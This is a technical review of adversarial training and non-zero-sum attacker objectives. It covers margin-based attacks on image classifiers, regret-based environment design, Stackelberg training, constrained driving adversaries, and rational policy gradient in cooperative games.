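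When a classifier with a fixed number of classes is right, its cross-entropy loss can't exceed a fixed limit. Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be arbitrarily large in this case, which is true of upper bounds in general but not of cross-entropy. If the right class has the highest probability among ten, that probability is at least 0.1, so a loss above 2.30 means the classifier is wrong. A loss below 0.69 means the right class has a probability above 0.5, so the classifier must be right. The loss can therefore mislead the attacker only between 0.69 and 2.30.

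### The margin and the BETA attack

Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the largest gap instead. They call the gap M_j the negative margin, because a positive value means a mistake. The largest M_j is −0.03 for change A and 0.20 for change B, so this attacker chooses B.

Their Proposition 1 covers the general case. Let η* and j* be the permitted change and the wrong class that give the largest margin. If that margin is positive, class j* outscores the right class under η*, so the classifier makes a mistake. If it is negative, the right class outscores every wrong class under every permitted change, so no attack on this image can succeed. If it is exactly zero, the outcome depends on how the classifier breaks ties. Maximising the margin therefore solves the attacker's original problem exactly, and the margin has a useful gradient.

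The defender keeps cross-entropy, which gives a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta^*),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \eta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y}M_j(x+\eta).$$

To train a classifier this way, Robey and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. For each wrong class, start from a random change within the limit.
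2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps that raise that class's margin, returning to the permitted range after each one.
3. Compare the results and keep the change with the largest margin.
4. Update the classifier to lower its cross-entropy on the image with that change.

The first three steps are an attack called BETA, short for Best Targeted Attack, and all four together are BETA adversarial training, or BETA-AT.

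The proposition assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, but gradient steps on a neural network may not reach it. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) notes that finding the optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The training loop also has not been proven to converge. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) leaves that analysis to future work.

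Even an attacker that finds the maximum cross-entropy can fail to cause a misclassification. In an example from the appendix of the original paper, an "image" is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the classifier's scores for three classes are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The image (0, −1) has scores 1, 0 and 0, the first class is correct, and the attacker can move the point by a distance of up to 0.8. The largest cross-entropy, 0.97, is at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still right. The largest margin is at about (0.57, −0.43), where the third class beats the first by 0.57 to 0.43, although the cross-entropy there is only 0.92. Maximizing cross-entropy moves the point straight up, which narrows the gap between the correct class and both wrong ones, while maximizing the margin moves it diagonally to favor one wrong class.

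Robey and colleagues conclude that the two sides must optimise different objectives. That follows for cross-entropy with three or more classes, but not for every loss. One multi-class version of the hinge loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ 1+\max_{j\ne y}M_j\big).$$

This loss is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, so the defender can safely minimise it as an upper bound on the classification error. It also rises with the largest margin, so an attacker that maximises it finds a mistake whenever one exists. Both sides could share this loss in a zero-sum game, and Proposition 1 would still hold for the attacker. The problem is therefore that both sides share cross-entropy, and giving them separate losses is one way to fix it.

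### Robust overfitting and the CIFAR-10 results

Robey and colleagues also argue that the mismatch explains robust overfitting, a known fault of adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the fault in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, after observing it on several datasets. They found that a classifier's error under attack on new images falls sharply when training first switches to smaller weight updates, then rises for the rest of training, even as its error under attack on the training images keeps falling. They remedied this with early stopping, which keeps the version of the classifier that did best on images held out from training. With early stopping, plain PGD training had an error of 43.2% under attack, close to the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a more elaborate method that also penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on the original and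 altered images.

To test their explanation, Robey and colleagues trained the same network, a ResNet-18, with several methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They tested both the best version saved during training and the last one against five attacks. Accuracy under any one attack can only overstate a classifier's robustness, so the lowest of the five figures is the most informative. All the methods below used ten gradient steps per attack, but BETA-AT took ten for each wrong class. (MART is a variant that treats misclassified training images differently.)

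| Training method | Accuracy without attack, best version | Lowest accuracy under attack, best version | Lowest accuracy under attack, last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA-AT | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |

BETA-AT barely declined between its best and last versions, while PGD training lost about four points. The size of BETA-AT's lead at the end of training depends on the attack. Against 40-step PGD, its last version scored 45.0%, compared with 39.5% for PGD training. Against APGD, a PGD attack that adapts its step size, the scores were 44.1% and 42.6%.

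Early stopping removes most of the lead. The best versions were 0.7 percentage points apart on the lowest accuracy and nearly equal under APGD, at 44.3% and 44.4%. Robey and colleagues claim only "comparable levels of robustness" to standard training in their abstract. Early stopping also takes little computation, whereas BETA-AT with ten classes builds nine altered images for every one it uses. Doubling BETA-AT's steps to 20 per class raised the lowest accuracy to 45.3%, but accuracy without an attack fell to 82.1%.

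The extra computation also makes it harder to tell what prevented the overfitting. BETA-AT changes the attacker's loss, but it also has the attacker run nine searches from different random starting points instead of one. Without a comparison to a cross-entropy attacker with nine random starts, we can't rule out that the wider search accounts for some or all of the benefit.

Although a weak attacker could explain why PGD training never produces a very robust classifier, it doesn't so easily explain why PGD training overfits. Robey and colleagues showed this overfitting with the same sort of attack, a PGD attack that uses cross-entropy. It succeeded less and less often on the training images but more and more often on new ones.

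Other researchers explain robust overfitting without faulting the shared loss. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to the labels: some training images are so hard to classify under attack that training on a single correct label amounts to training on noise. The study found no robust overfitting when the permitted changes were small. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise reports a weaker effect at a limit of 2 than at 8, and explains overfitting in terms of the features that classes share. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) builds on work that attributes overfitting to the kinks that the attacker's maximisation creates in the defender's loss. Its method smooths the problem and reduces overfitting while keeping the usual minimax objective. So a non-zero-sum game isn't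 necessary for avoiding robust overfitting, even if BETA-AT is one way to do it.

An earlier experiment by Gowal and colleagues also gives some reason for caution about margin attackers. They found that a margin loss for the attacker caused noticeable gradient masking, in which a classifier learns to make its gradients uninformative, so that weak attacks fail but stronger ones still succeed. In one extreme case with MART, accuracy dropped from 71.1% under a 20-step attack to 60.6% under a stronger set of attacks. BETA-AT with ten steps shows little sign of this, since its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower under APGD than under 40-step PGD. With 20 steps the gap was 3.9 points, compared with 1.6 for PGD training. AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, would have been a better check, but Robey and colleagues didn't run it on their trained classifiers.

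Robey and colleagues also compared BETA with AutoAttack as an attack, and here the results are stronger. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 classifiers, BETA's accuracy estimates were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, and BETA was about five times as fast. But the targeted version of APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, did as well as BETA or very slightly better on all nine with the same number of steps. Gowal and colleagues were already using an attack that targets each wrong class separately for evaluation in 2020. Robey and colleagues' contributions were a proof that covers non-linear classifiers and the use of the attack in training.

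### Whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning

Robey and colleagues want to solve a game that is zero-sum in classification error. They give the attacker a different loss from the defender's so that it maximises that error more faithfully than an attacker trained on cross-entropy would. Their reasoning depends on the gap between the error the designer cares about and the loss the attacker optimises.

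In reinforcement learning, the attacker can often avoid the gap. PGD needs a gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, but a policy can learn from rewards that jump between 0 and 1. An attacker that pushes a robot can earn a reward when the robot falls. If the defender loses the same amount for a fall and nothing else affects the rewards, the game is zero-sum, and the argument for different losses is no reason to change it. The same is true of Littman's soccer game, where winning is both the goal and the reward.

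Robots usually train on something more complicated. The reward for a walking robot may combine matching a commanded speed, lifting the feet high enough and keeping joint torques low. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested what happens when an attacker receives the negative of such a reward. Their own attacker, for a four-legged robot, instead received

$$r_A=-\mathbf{1}\{\text{robot has not failed}\}+r_{\text{aux}}$$

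where the auxiliary term r_aux rewards tilting, shaking and excessive torque. They then removed parts of this reward to see which ones mattered:

| Attacker's reward | Training iterations to converge | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the walking reward | 320 | No |
| Without the penalty for each step the robot survives | 280 | No |
| Without the tilt and shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
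| Without the torque term | 720 | Yes |

The zero-sum attacker made the robot track its speed badly and strain its joints, but didn't topple it. Shi and colleagues explain that a fall scores 0, whereas bad walking earns penalties, so an attacker minimizing the score does better by keeping the robot on its feet and walking badly. They compare this to the problem with cross-entropy, citing Robey and colleagues.

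This is the best evidence that the argument transfers, because only the attacker's reward changes. It also shows why designers still use proxies in reinforcement learning. An untrained attacker rarely causes a fall, and without some of the auxiliary terms, learning took nearly three times as long. But those terms weren't enough on their own, and there is no proof that maximising them causes a failure, as there is for the margin.

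The experiment is small, with one pass-or-fail result for each reward, and it tests attackers rather than the defenders trained against them. Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned a controller against their attacker, and newly trained attackers could not make it fail. They didn't fine-tune another controller against the zero-sum attacker, so we don't know how much changing the reward helps the defender.

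The defender's half of the argument is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. Low cross-entropy guarantees that a classifier makes few mistakes, but a robot can earn a high return and still fall often. Suppose one robot runs 100 metres on 90% of its attempts and falls at the start of the rest, while another always walks 50 metres safely. The runner averages 90 metres to the walker's 50, even though it is the only one that falls. A better objective for the attacker doesn't fix this, so the designer would also have to include falls in the defender's reward or set a limit on them.

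Robust overfitting may not carry over to reinforcement learning either. In image classification, it is a gap in accuracy under attack between a fixed set of training images, which the classifier sees repeatedly, and new images. A robot in a simulator generates new experience on every walk. It can still overfit to one attacker's behavior, as Pinto and colleagues warned, but that is a different problem. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, nevertheless cite weak attackers and robust overfitting as reasons for a non-zero-sum game, without comparing their method with a zero-sum one.

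Robey and colleagues object that the cross-entropy attacker misses failures it could have caused. Ma and colleagues changed the attacker's reward because of the opposite problem. Attackers of simulated cars and walkers often caused so many failures that the defender learned little, and rewarding those attackers more directly for failure would probably make this worse.

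## Training environments that are hard but solvable

An attacker that designs the defender's whole task can guarantee failure by making the task impossible. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem in a maze game. The attacker places the defender, a goal and up to 50 blocks on a 13-by-13 grid. The defender has to find the goal while seeing only a 5-by-5 patch. When the attacker's reward was the negative of the defender's return, the attacker built mazes with unreachable goals. Every action in such a maze earns the defender zero, so the defender has nothing to learn from.

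Placing the blocks at random avoids this, but random blocks rarely form anything like a maze. The designer wants tasks, or "levels", that are difficult but possible for the defender.

### Rewarding the attacker for regret

Dennis and colleagues reward the attacker for the defender's regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the defender got. Suppose the attacker can choose among three mazes:

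| Maze | Best possible return | Defender's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard but solvable | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax attacker chooses the impossible maze, where the defender's return is lowest, while an attacker that maximises regret chooses the hard one. If training then raises the defender's return on the hard maze to 7.5, the regret there falls to 0.5 and the attacker switches to the easy maze, where the defender can still gain one point. Regret on the impossible maze is always zero, because no other policy could do better there.

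Nobody knows the best possible return in advance, so the method, called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), estimates it with a second agent. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The attacker builds a maze.
2. The defender and the second agent each attempt it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the defender's average return.
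4. The attacker trains to raise this number. The second agent trains to do well in the maze, and the defender trains to close the gap.

The attacker's choice therefore depends on how good the second agent is. If that agent also scores only 2 on the hard maze, the estimated regret there is zero and the attacker gains more from an easier one. Faster solutions also earn more, so the attacker does best with the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the defender can't. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find harder mazes.

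In the table, the defender's return and the attacker's regret add up to 10, 8 or 0, so the game isn't zero-sum if the defender's payoff is its return. But the sum is always the best possible return, which depends on the maze and not on what the defender does. Subtracting it from the defender's payoff therefore leaves the equilibria unchanged, as with the attacker's private cost in the guarding game, and makes the game zero-sum, with the attacker maximizing regret and the defender minimizing it.

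Dennis and colleagues use the zero-sum form in their main proof. They treat the attacker and the second agent as one player and apply the minimax theorem. If that pair makes its best joint response to the defender, the defender's equilibrium policy has minimax regret, meaning its largest regret over all levels is as small as possible.

A policy with minimax regret can be very different from one with the best worst-case return. In an example from the paper, policy A scores 0 in each of two environments, while policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. A has the better worst-case return, but its largest regret is 100 and B's is 1, so minimax regret favours B. The paper also proves a general result for settings where every outcome is a clear success or a clear failure, and returns vary less within each class than the gap between the classes. If some policy in such a setting succeeds wherever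 success is possible, then every minimax regret policy does too.

### How well PAIRED worked

For comparison, Dennis and colleagues trained a minimax attacker with the same design but no second agent. They tested the defenders on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. In a labyrinth, defenders trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of attempts, those trained with the minimax attacker in 10%, and those trained on random mazes in none. In another difficult maze, defenders trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 18% of attempts and the others in none. In two easier tests with scattered blocks, all the defenders did well, although those trained with the minimax attacker did significantly worse when there were 50 blocks.

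This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the attacker's objective, but the PAIRED defenders in these tests trained on regret instead of ordinary return. The two rewards give the defender the same best responses, though one can be harder to learn from than the other. In a separate experiment, agents trained on ordinary return learned to solve more complex mazes, possibly because regret also varies with the other agent's luck.

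The way the attacker built mazes also mattered. In one variant, it chose what to put on each of the 169 tiles in order. Defenders then solved mazes with an average path length of only about 2, compared with about 15 in the usual version. The researchers suspect that an untrained attacker with these controls builds mostly impossible mazes. Both agents score zero on an impossible maze, so the regret is also zero, and the attacker gets no signal that would lead it to better mazes unless it sometimes builds a solvable one.

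A second experiment used a one-legged hopping robot and an attacker that could twist its joints. The attacker's strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds. At full strength, the minimax attacker drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED attacker left the task solvable. The PAIRED robot also coped better with changes in mass and friction. However, the minimax attacker had no limit on its strength after round 300, so the experiment doesn't compare regret with a well-chosen cap like RARL's.

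### Levels with regret that training can't remove

Regret can be high on levels where the defender has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that ends in a fork. The goal is to the left or the right, and the defender can't see which. The correct choice earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so a guess earns 0 on average. Someone who knew the answer would earn 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long the defender trains.

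In this example, the regret in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so an attacker that maximises regret ends up choosing only forks. The defender can reach the lowest possible worst-case regret by guessing at forks, even if it cannot solve a maze.

The remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. Once the defender reaches minimax regret, ReMiDi freezes the defender's behaviour in every situation that could arise on the highest-regret levels. It then starts a new regret game on the remaining levels and repeats the process. The defender keeps its worst-case guarantee while it improves on the other levels.

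Beukman and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with two kinds of level. In one, the robot had to walk while the attacker distorted its motor commands. In the other, it received a large reward or penalty depending on whether it guessed an arbitrary hidden action. On ordinary walking after training, a two-legged robot scored 344 with ReMiDi, 126 with a regret attacker and 148 with a minimax attacker. A four-legged "ant" scored 257, −50 and −49 respectively.

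The researchers built these levels to produce the problem, which they acknowledge wasn't a major one in many earlier benchmarks. If one policy can do well on every level, no regret is irreducible. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise on which levels, which is often impractical.

### Errors in estimating regret

Many later methods generate levels at random instead of using a learned attacker. They score each level with an estimate of regret and train the defender repeatedly on the highest-scoring ones. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) points out that random search rarely finds suitable levels when there are many possible levels. Its method, ACCEL, makes small random changes to levels that have already scored well.

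*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual scores estimate regret poorly. One, MaxMC, compares the defender's highest return so far on a level with the return it predicts for itself, and another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results beat the defender's predictions. The researchers collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from those the robot always failed to those it always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, and positive value loss gave many solved levels scores as high as those of levels the robot could still learn from. Much of the training therefore went to levels the robot had already mastered.

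An alternative to regret is a score called learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the defender's success rate on a level. It is 0.25 when the defender succeeds half the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and zero for levels that are impossible or mastered. Learnability departs from a zero-sum game more clearly than regret does, because if the defender's success rate on a level rises from 10% to 50%, its return and the level's score both go up.

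In three sets of tasks, the researchers tested each defender on its own worst levels. Defenders trained on learnable levels did better than those trained with the usual scores or on random levels. They also did better in a fourth set, in which several robots navigate at once, on both hand-designed and random maps. In the single-robot navigation task, however, all the methods had similar average success rates on random levels. This definition of learnability applies only to tasks with a simple success or failure, and measuring p takes many extra attempts.

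The same study supports regret as a goal when it can be measured. In one test, the researchers scored each level by the defender's failure rate, 1 − p, and allowed only levels they knew to be solvable. This did as well as learnability, but it did poorly without the restriction because impossible levels, with a failure rate of 100%, score highest. The failure rate alone is a minimax attacker's objective, so most of the benefit came from excluding impossible levels.

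In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) propose a better estimate of regret. Their score is high when the defender reaches a position from which it predicts a good result and then does worse than predicted. In their experiments, the score improved every method they combined it with. But the defender's predictions can be too optimistic on impossible levels, so they give a score of zero to any level the defender has never solved. This rule also excludes solvable levels that the defender has not yet solved, where its regret may be largest.

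Learned attackers such as PAIRED's have generally done worse than methods that replay random levels. A PAIRED attacker places every block before it gets any reward, so it can't easily tell which block made the maze hard. Mead and colleagues address this by having the attacker build the level while the defender explores it, and rewarding the attacker along the way. Their method had its largest advantage in large environments, where random generation seldom produces useful levels.

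Researchers haven't settled on one score. *TRACED* (2025) proposes another approximation of regret, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, citing Rutherford and colleagues' findings as the reason.

### Making the defender a Stackelberg leader

Huang and colleagues also reward the attacker for leaving the task solvable, but they let the strength of that incentive vary. Their attacker's objective, U_A, gives weight α to lowering the defender's return J and weight 1 − α to raising the best possible return V*. In the three mazes above, U_A is 10 − 19α for the easy maze, 8 − 10α for the hard one and 0 for the impossible one. The attacker therefore picks the easy maze when α is below about 0.22, the hard one when α is between about 0.22 and 0.8, and the impossible one when α is above 0.8. PAIRED's objective corresponds to α = 0.5.

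A designer can fix α or let it adapt during training. Let g₁ be the direction in which the attacker should change its policy to lower the defender's return fastest, and g₂ the direction that raises V* fastest. The adaptive version moves α gradually towards the value that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\|\alpha g_1+(1-\alpha)g_2\|^2,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The combined step then improves both goals if any step can. For example, if g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), the solution is α = 0.2, and the combined direction (0.4, 0.8) improves both at the same rate. If g₁ and g₂ are exact opposites of equal length, the attacker can hurt the defender only by making the task equally worse for everyone. The combined step is then zero at α = 0.5, so the attacker stops changing once α reaches that value.

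The defender's training changes too. Ordinary training treats the attacker's current policy as fixed. As the leader in a Stackelberg game, the defender also takes into account how the attacker will respond, which can let it benefit from commitment as in the guarding example. Write μ and ν for the parameters of the defender's and attacker's policies, and ν* for the attacker's best response. The defender follows the gradient

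$$\frac{dJ}{d\mu}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\mu}+\frac{d\nu^*}{d\mu}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\nu},\qquad
\frac{d\nu^*}{d\mu}=\frac{\partial^2U_A}{\partial\mu\,\partial\nu}\Big(-\frac{\partial^2U_A}{\partial\nu^2}\Big)^{-1}.$$

For a walking robot, the first term measures how a change of gait would affect the return if the pushes stayed the same. The second adds the effect of the new pushes that the change would provoke. The attacker can't improve on its best response, so ∂U_A/∂ν is zero there and must stay zero as μ changes. This condition gives the formula for dν*/dμ.

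In a zero-sum game, U_A = −J, so ∂J/∂ν is also zero at the attacker's best response and the second term disappears. Anticipating a perfect response therefore changes the defender's gradient only when the game is not zero-sum. In practice, the attacker is still learning, so the term can affect the gradient in zero-sum training too.

The extra term takes a lot of computation because the number of second derivatives grows with the square of the number of parameters. The method is also guaranteed to converge only if it starts near a suitable solution, and that solution may not be the best one.

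Huang and colleagues first tested the method on a car that has to merge onto a highway while the attacker controls how aggressively another car drives. In zero-sum training, the attacker learned within about 20 rounds to block the lane before the merging car could enter it. The defender learned only to drive to the end of the ramp, and its reward fell to the lowest possible value. With α = 0.5 and the Stackelberg gradient, the defender learned to enter the middle lane and move straight on to the far one. Its reward was also higher and less variable at other levels of aggression. Because both the attacker's objective and the learning algorithm differed, this result doesn't show which one helped.

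The researchers tested the two changes separately in their second task, where a simulated spacecraft has to land while the attacker delays its commands by up to ten steps. They first kept the Stackelberg algorithm and varied only α. At 0.4 and 0.5, the defender remained robust to different delays. At 0.6 and at 1, which gives the attacker the zero-sum objective, it became too cautious. At 0, it wasn't robust. The adaptive weight did about as well as the best fixed ones. They then held α at 0.5 and compared learning algorithms. The Stackelberg algorithm trained more steadily and gave less variable results than two standard alternatives.

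Both changes therefore seem to have helped, and the test of α is direct evidence that moving away from the zero-sum payoff improved the defender. But each setting had only five training runs, and the drop in performance between 0.5 and 0.6 suggests that a fixed weight needs careful tuning.

### Changing only the order of moves

A Stackelberg method can also leave the payoffs alone. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, train teams of cooperating agents with a method called ERNIE. For each agent, an attacker looks for the small change δ to its observation o that most alters its behaviour:

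$$R(o;\mu)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(\pi_\mu(o+\delta),\,\pi_\mu(o)\big)$$

Here π_μ(o) is the agent's choice of action, or its probabilities for each action, and D measures the difference between two such choices. The agents minimise their ordinary training loss plus a weight times R, so they learn policies that change little when their observations are slightly wrong.

In the ordinary version, the attacker finds δ in several gradient steps, and the agents then treat δ as fixed. In the Stackelberg version, the agents treat δ as the outcome of those steps and calculate how changing their own policy would alter it. The attacker maximises the same D in both versions, so only the order of moves changes. The underlying conflict is zero-sum because the agents' ordinary loss doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker can't affect it.

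If the attacker found the exact worst δ, and that δ was unique, the extra term in the agents' gradient would be zero, as in any other zero-sum game. The Stackelberg correction can help because the attacker's few gradient steps usually don't reach the worst δ. It also needs much less computation than the method of Huang and colleagues, because it differentiates through those steps instead of inverting a large matrix.

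Bukharin and colleagues tested ERNIE on traffic lights at four junctions. They did ten training runs with and without the Stackelberg step and evaluated them with different car speeds and noisy observations. The Stackelberg version did better in both tests. ERNIE improved on training without an attacker by avoiding bad runs, since the best runs of all the methods were about equally good. These results suggest that part of the improvement from Stackelberg methods can come from steadier learning, even when the payoffs stay zero-sum.

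### Limits on adversarial traffic

In driving simulators, an attacker often controls the cars around the one being tested. It can cause a crash by making one of them swerve into the tested car's path too late for any driver to react, but such a crash is no evidence of how well the tested car drives. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) calls an adversary reasonable if the tested car could still avoid a collision by driving well enough.

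Their limit is the car's "largest feasible region", the set of states from which at least one driving policy can stay safe. Let h(s) be −1 when every other vehicle is beyond a set distance and a positive number when one is closer. The region contains the states where

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_t h(s_t)\le 0.$$

The car's own driving record isn't enough to identify all the situations in which a crash can be avoided, because a better driver might have avoided crashing where the car did not. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate this set of situations beforehand from recordings of several driving systems, including unsafe drives.

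While the tested car is inside the region and stays there, the attacker trains on its adversarial reward. Once the car leaves the region, or is about to, the attacker trains only to reduce the danger. Because the attacker trains on only one objective at a time, no weight is needed to balance causing trouble against leaving the car a way out.

The researchers compared this with an attacker with no limit and one that received a fixed penalty whenever the car left its feasible region. The table gives results from junctions in two simulated towns. The "infeasible" columns show how often the car was outside that region.

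| Attacker | Collisions, Town05 | Infeasible, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | Infeasible, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 37.5% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Fixed penalty | 11.3% | 34.9% | 24.3% | 45.4% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 27.2% |

The fixed penalty cut collisions sharply in one town and only slightly in the other, while FREA cut them sharply in both. FREA's attackers still produced more near misses than ordinary traffic, and about as many as the attacker with the fixed penalty, which suggests they didn't reduce collisions just by being timid. However, FREA didn't enforce its limit strictly. In Town05, the infeasible figure was only 4.5 percentage points lower than with no limit.

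The limit also made test results depend less on which driving system the attacker trained against. In Town05, a driving system called PlanT crashed in 61% of tests against an unlimited attacker trained against a different system, and in 45% against one trained against PlanT. With FREA, the figures were 10% and 9%.

These experiments evaluate existing driving systems, so they don't measure whether training against a reasonable adversary makes a better driver. The estimated region also varied with the training settings, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to a shortage of recorded data. FREA's attackers tended to break traffic rules, because the limit depends only on whether the tested car can avoid a crash.

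## Cooperative games: requiring the adversary to act rationally

In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, and an attacker can take the place of the defender's partner. A common test is Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Researchers often train the cooks by self-play, in which each cook practises with a copy of itself. The copies can come to depend on shared habits. For example, if both always walk clockwise around the kitchen, neither learns what to do when a partner comes the other way.

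An attacker that searches for such habits could make the defender more adaptable. But it can also lower the score without finding any weakness, by refusing to cooperate.

### Self-sabotage

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, illustrate the problem with a small game. The defender picks a row, the attacker picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell:

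| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In plain adversarial training, the attacker minimises the defender's reward, so it always plays E. Both players then get −1 whichever row the defender picks, so the defender has nothing to learn. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage because the attacker acts against its own interest in the underlying game. Attackers of language models can fail similarly by writing gibberish.

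Rewarding the attacker for regret, as PAIRED does, is not enough when the attacker is a partner instead of a maze. Unlike a maze, which is the same for every agent, a partner can learn to cooperate with PAIRED's second agent and sabotage the defender. This makes the regret large but reveals no weakness in the defender.

### The rationality constraint

Lauffer and colleagues let the attacker keep its hostile goal but limit it to policies that would make sense with some partner. Write J for the defender's return, J_A for the attacker's own return in the underlying game, and μ and ν for their policies. The attacker's problem becomes

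$$\min_\nu J(\mu,\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nu\in\arg\max_{\nu'}J_A(\mu',\nu')\ \text{ for some }\mu'.$$

In rationality-preserving policy optimisation, the attacker's policy must be a best response to at least one partner μ′, which need not be the defender the attacker faces.

In the small game, E is never a best response, since C and D always earn at least 0. C is a best response to a partner who plays A at least half the time, and D is a best response to one who plays B at least half the time. If the defender always plays A, the constrained attacker plays D, and the defender gets 0. Unlike E, this attack exposes a weakness the defender can fix by playing B more often. If the defender plays A with probability p, its worst average payoff is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The best choice is p = 0.5, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

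The constraint has no effect in a zero-sum game. Because J_A = −J, the policy that hurts the current defender most is also the attacker's best response to that defender, so μ′ = μ satisfies the constraint.

A rational attacker can still act against the defender's interests if the players' interests partly conflict. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. Driving straight is a best response to a driver who swerves, so the rationality constraint permits it. Lauffer and colleagues found that the attacker always drove straight, with or without the constraint, and that the defender learned to swerve.

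Plain adversarial training gives the two sides exactly opposite goals, although the underlying games are cooperative or mixed. Requiring the attacker to act rationally keeps these goals but rules out some of its policies, much as a cap on force does for a robot's attacker. Unlike a force cap, this constraint uses the underlying non-zero-sum rewards to determine which policies to rule out.

### Rational policy gradient

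Checking whether a neural network's policy is a best response to some partner would require searching over all possible partners. Lauffer and colleagues approximate this constraint with a training method called rational policy gradient. They give the attacker a training partner, the manipulator, and train the attacker only to earn its own reward with that partner. The manipulator trains to make the attacker do badly with the real defender, but it can influence the attacker only by changing which behavior earns the attacker reward in training.

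One round of training has five steps:

1. Copy the attacker.
2. Let the copy play with the manipulator and take one or more learning steps towards a higher reward. These are the look-ahead steps.
3. Let the updated copy play with the defender and record the defender's reward.
4. Change the manipulator's policy in the direction that would have made this reward lower.
5. Give the real attacker one ordinary learning step with the new manipulator.

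The defender trains as usual to do well with the attacker. It needs no manipulator because its goal is already rational. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

Step 4 requires the manipulator to know how its behaviour affects the attacker's learning. Let θ and φ be the parameters of the attacker and the manipulator, α the size of a learning step, and O the hostile objective. After one look-ahead step, the attacker's parameters are

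$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\frac{\partial J_A(\theta,\phi)}{\partial\theta},$$

and the manipulator follows

$$\frac{dO(\theta')}{d\phi}=\frac{d\theta'}{d\phi}\,\frac{\partial O}{\partial\theta'},\qquad \frac{d\theta'}{d\phi}=\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2J_A}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}.$$

The second derivative measures how a change in the manipulator would alter the attacker's next learning update. Using another agent's learning rule in this way is called opponent shaping.

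The small game gives a worked example. Suppose the attacker plays D with probability q and C otherwise, while the manipulator plays B with probability m and A otherwise. Their reward together is qm + (1 − q)(1 − m), which changes with q at a rate of 2m − 1. A learning step of size 0.1 therefore moves q to

$$q'=q+0.1\,(2m-1).$$

If the real defender plays A 80% of the time, its reward is 0.8(1 − q′) + 0.2q′ = 0.8 − 0.6q′. Raising m by 0.1 would raise q′ by 0.02 and lower the defender's reward by 0.012. The manipulator therefore learns to play B more often, which teaches the attacker to play D. No manipulator can teach the attacker to play E, because E earns −1 with every partner.

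More look-ahead steps make training more stable. In the small game, the even mix of A and B is an unstable equilibrium, and the players' strategies can cycle around it. With enough look-ahead, the manipulator can anticipate how the defender would respond to a change, and training settles on the even mix. In rock-paper-scissors, Lauffer and colleagues needed more than eight steps for training to settle.

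The manipulator can also exploit gaps in the attacker's training. An attacker trained only with its manipulator may never have seen the situations that arise with the real defender, and may fail in them for that reason. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add partner-play regularisation, which is some training with the real defender, with a small weight on the shared reward. This gives the attacker a slight incentive to cooperate with the defender it is supposed to expose, and if the weight is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

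### Agents with different strategies

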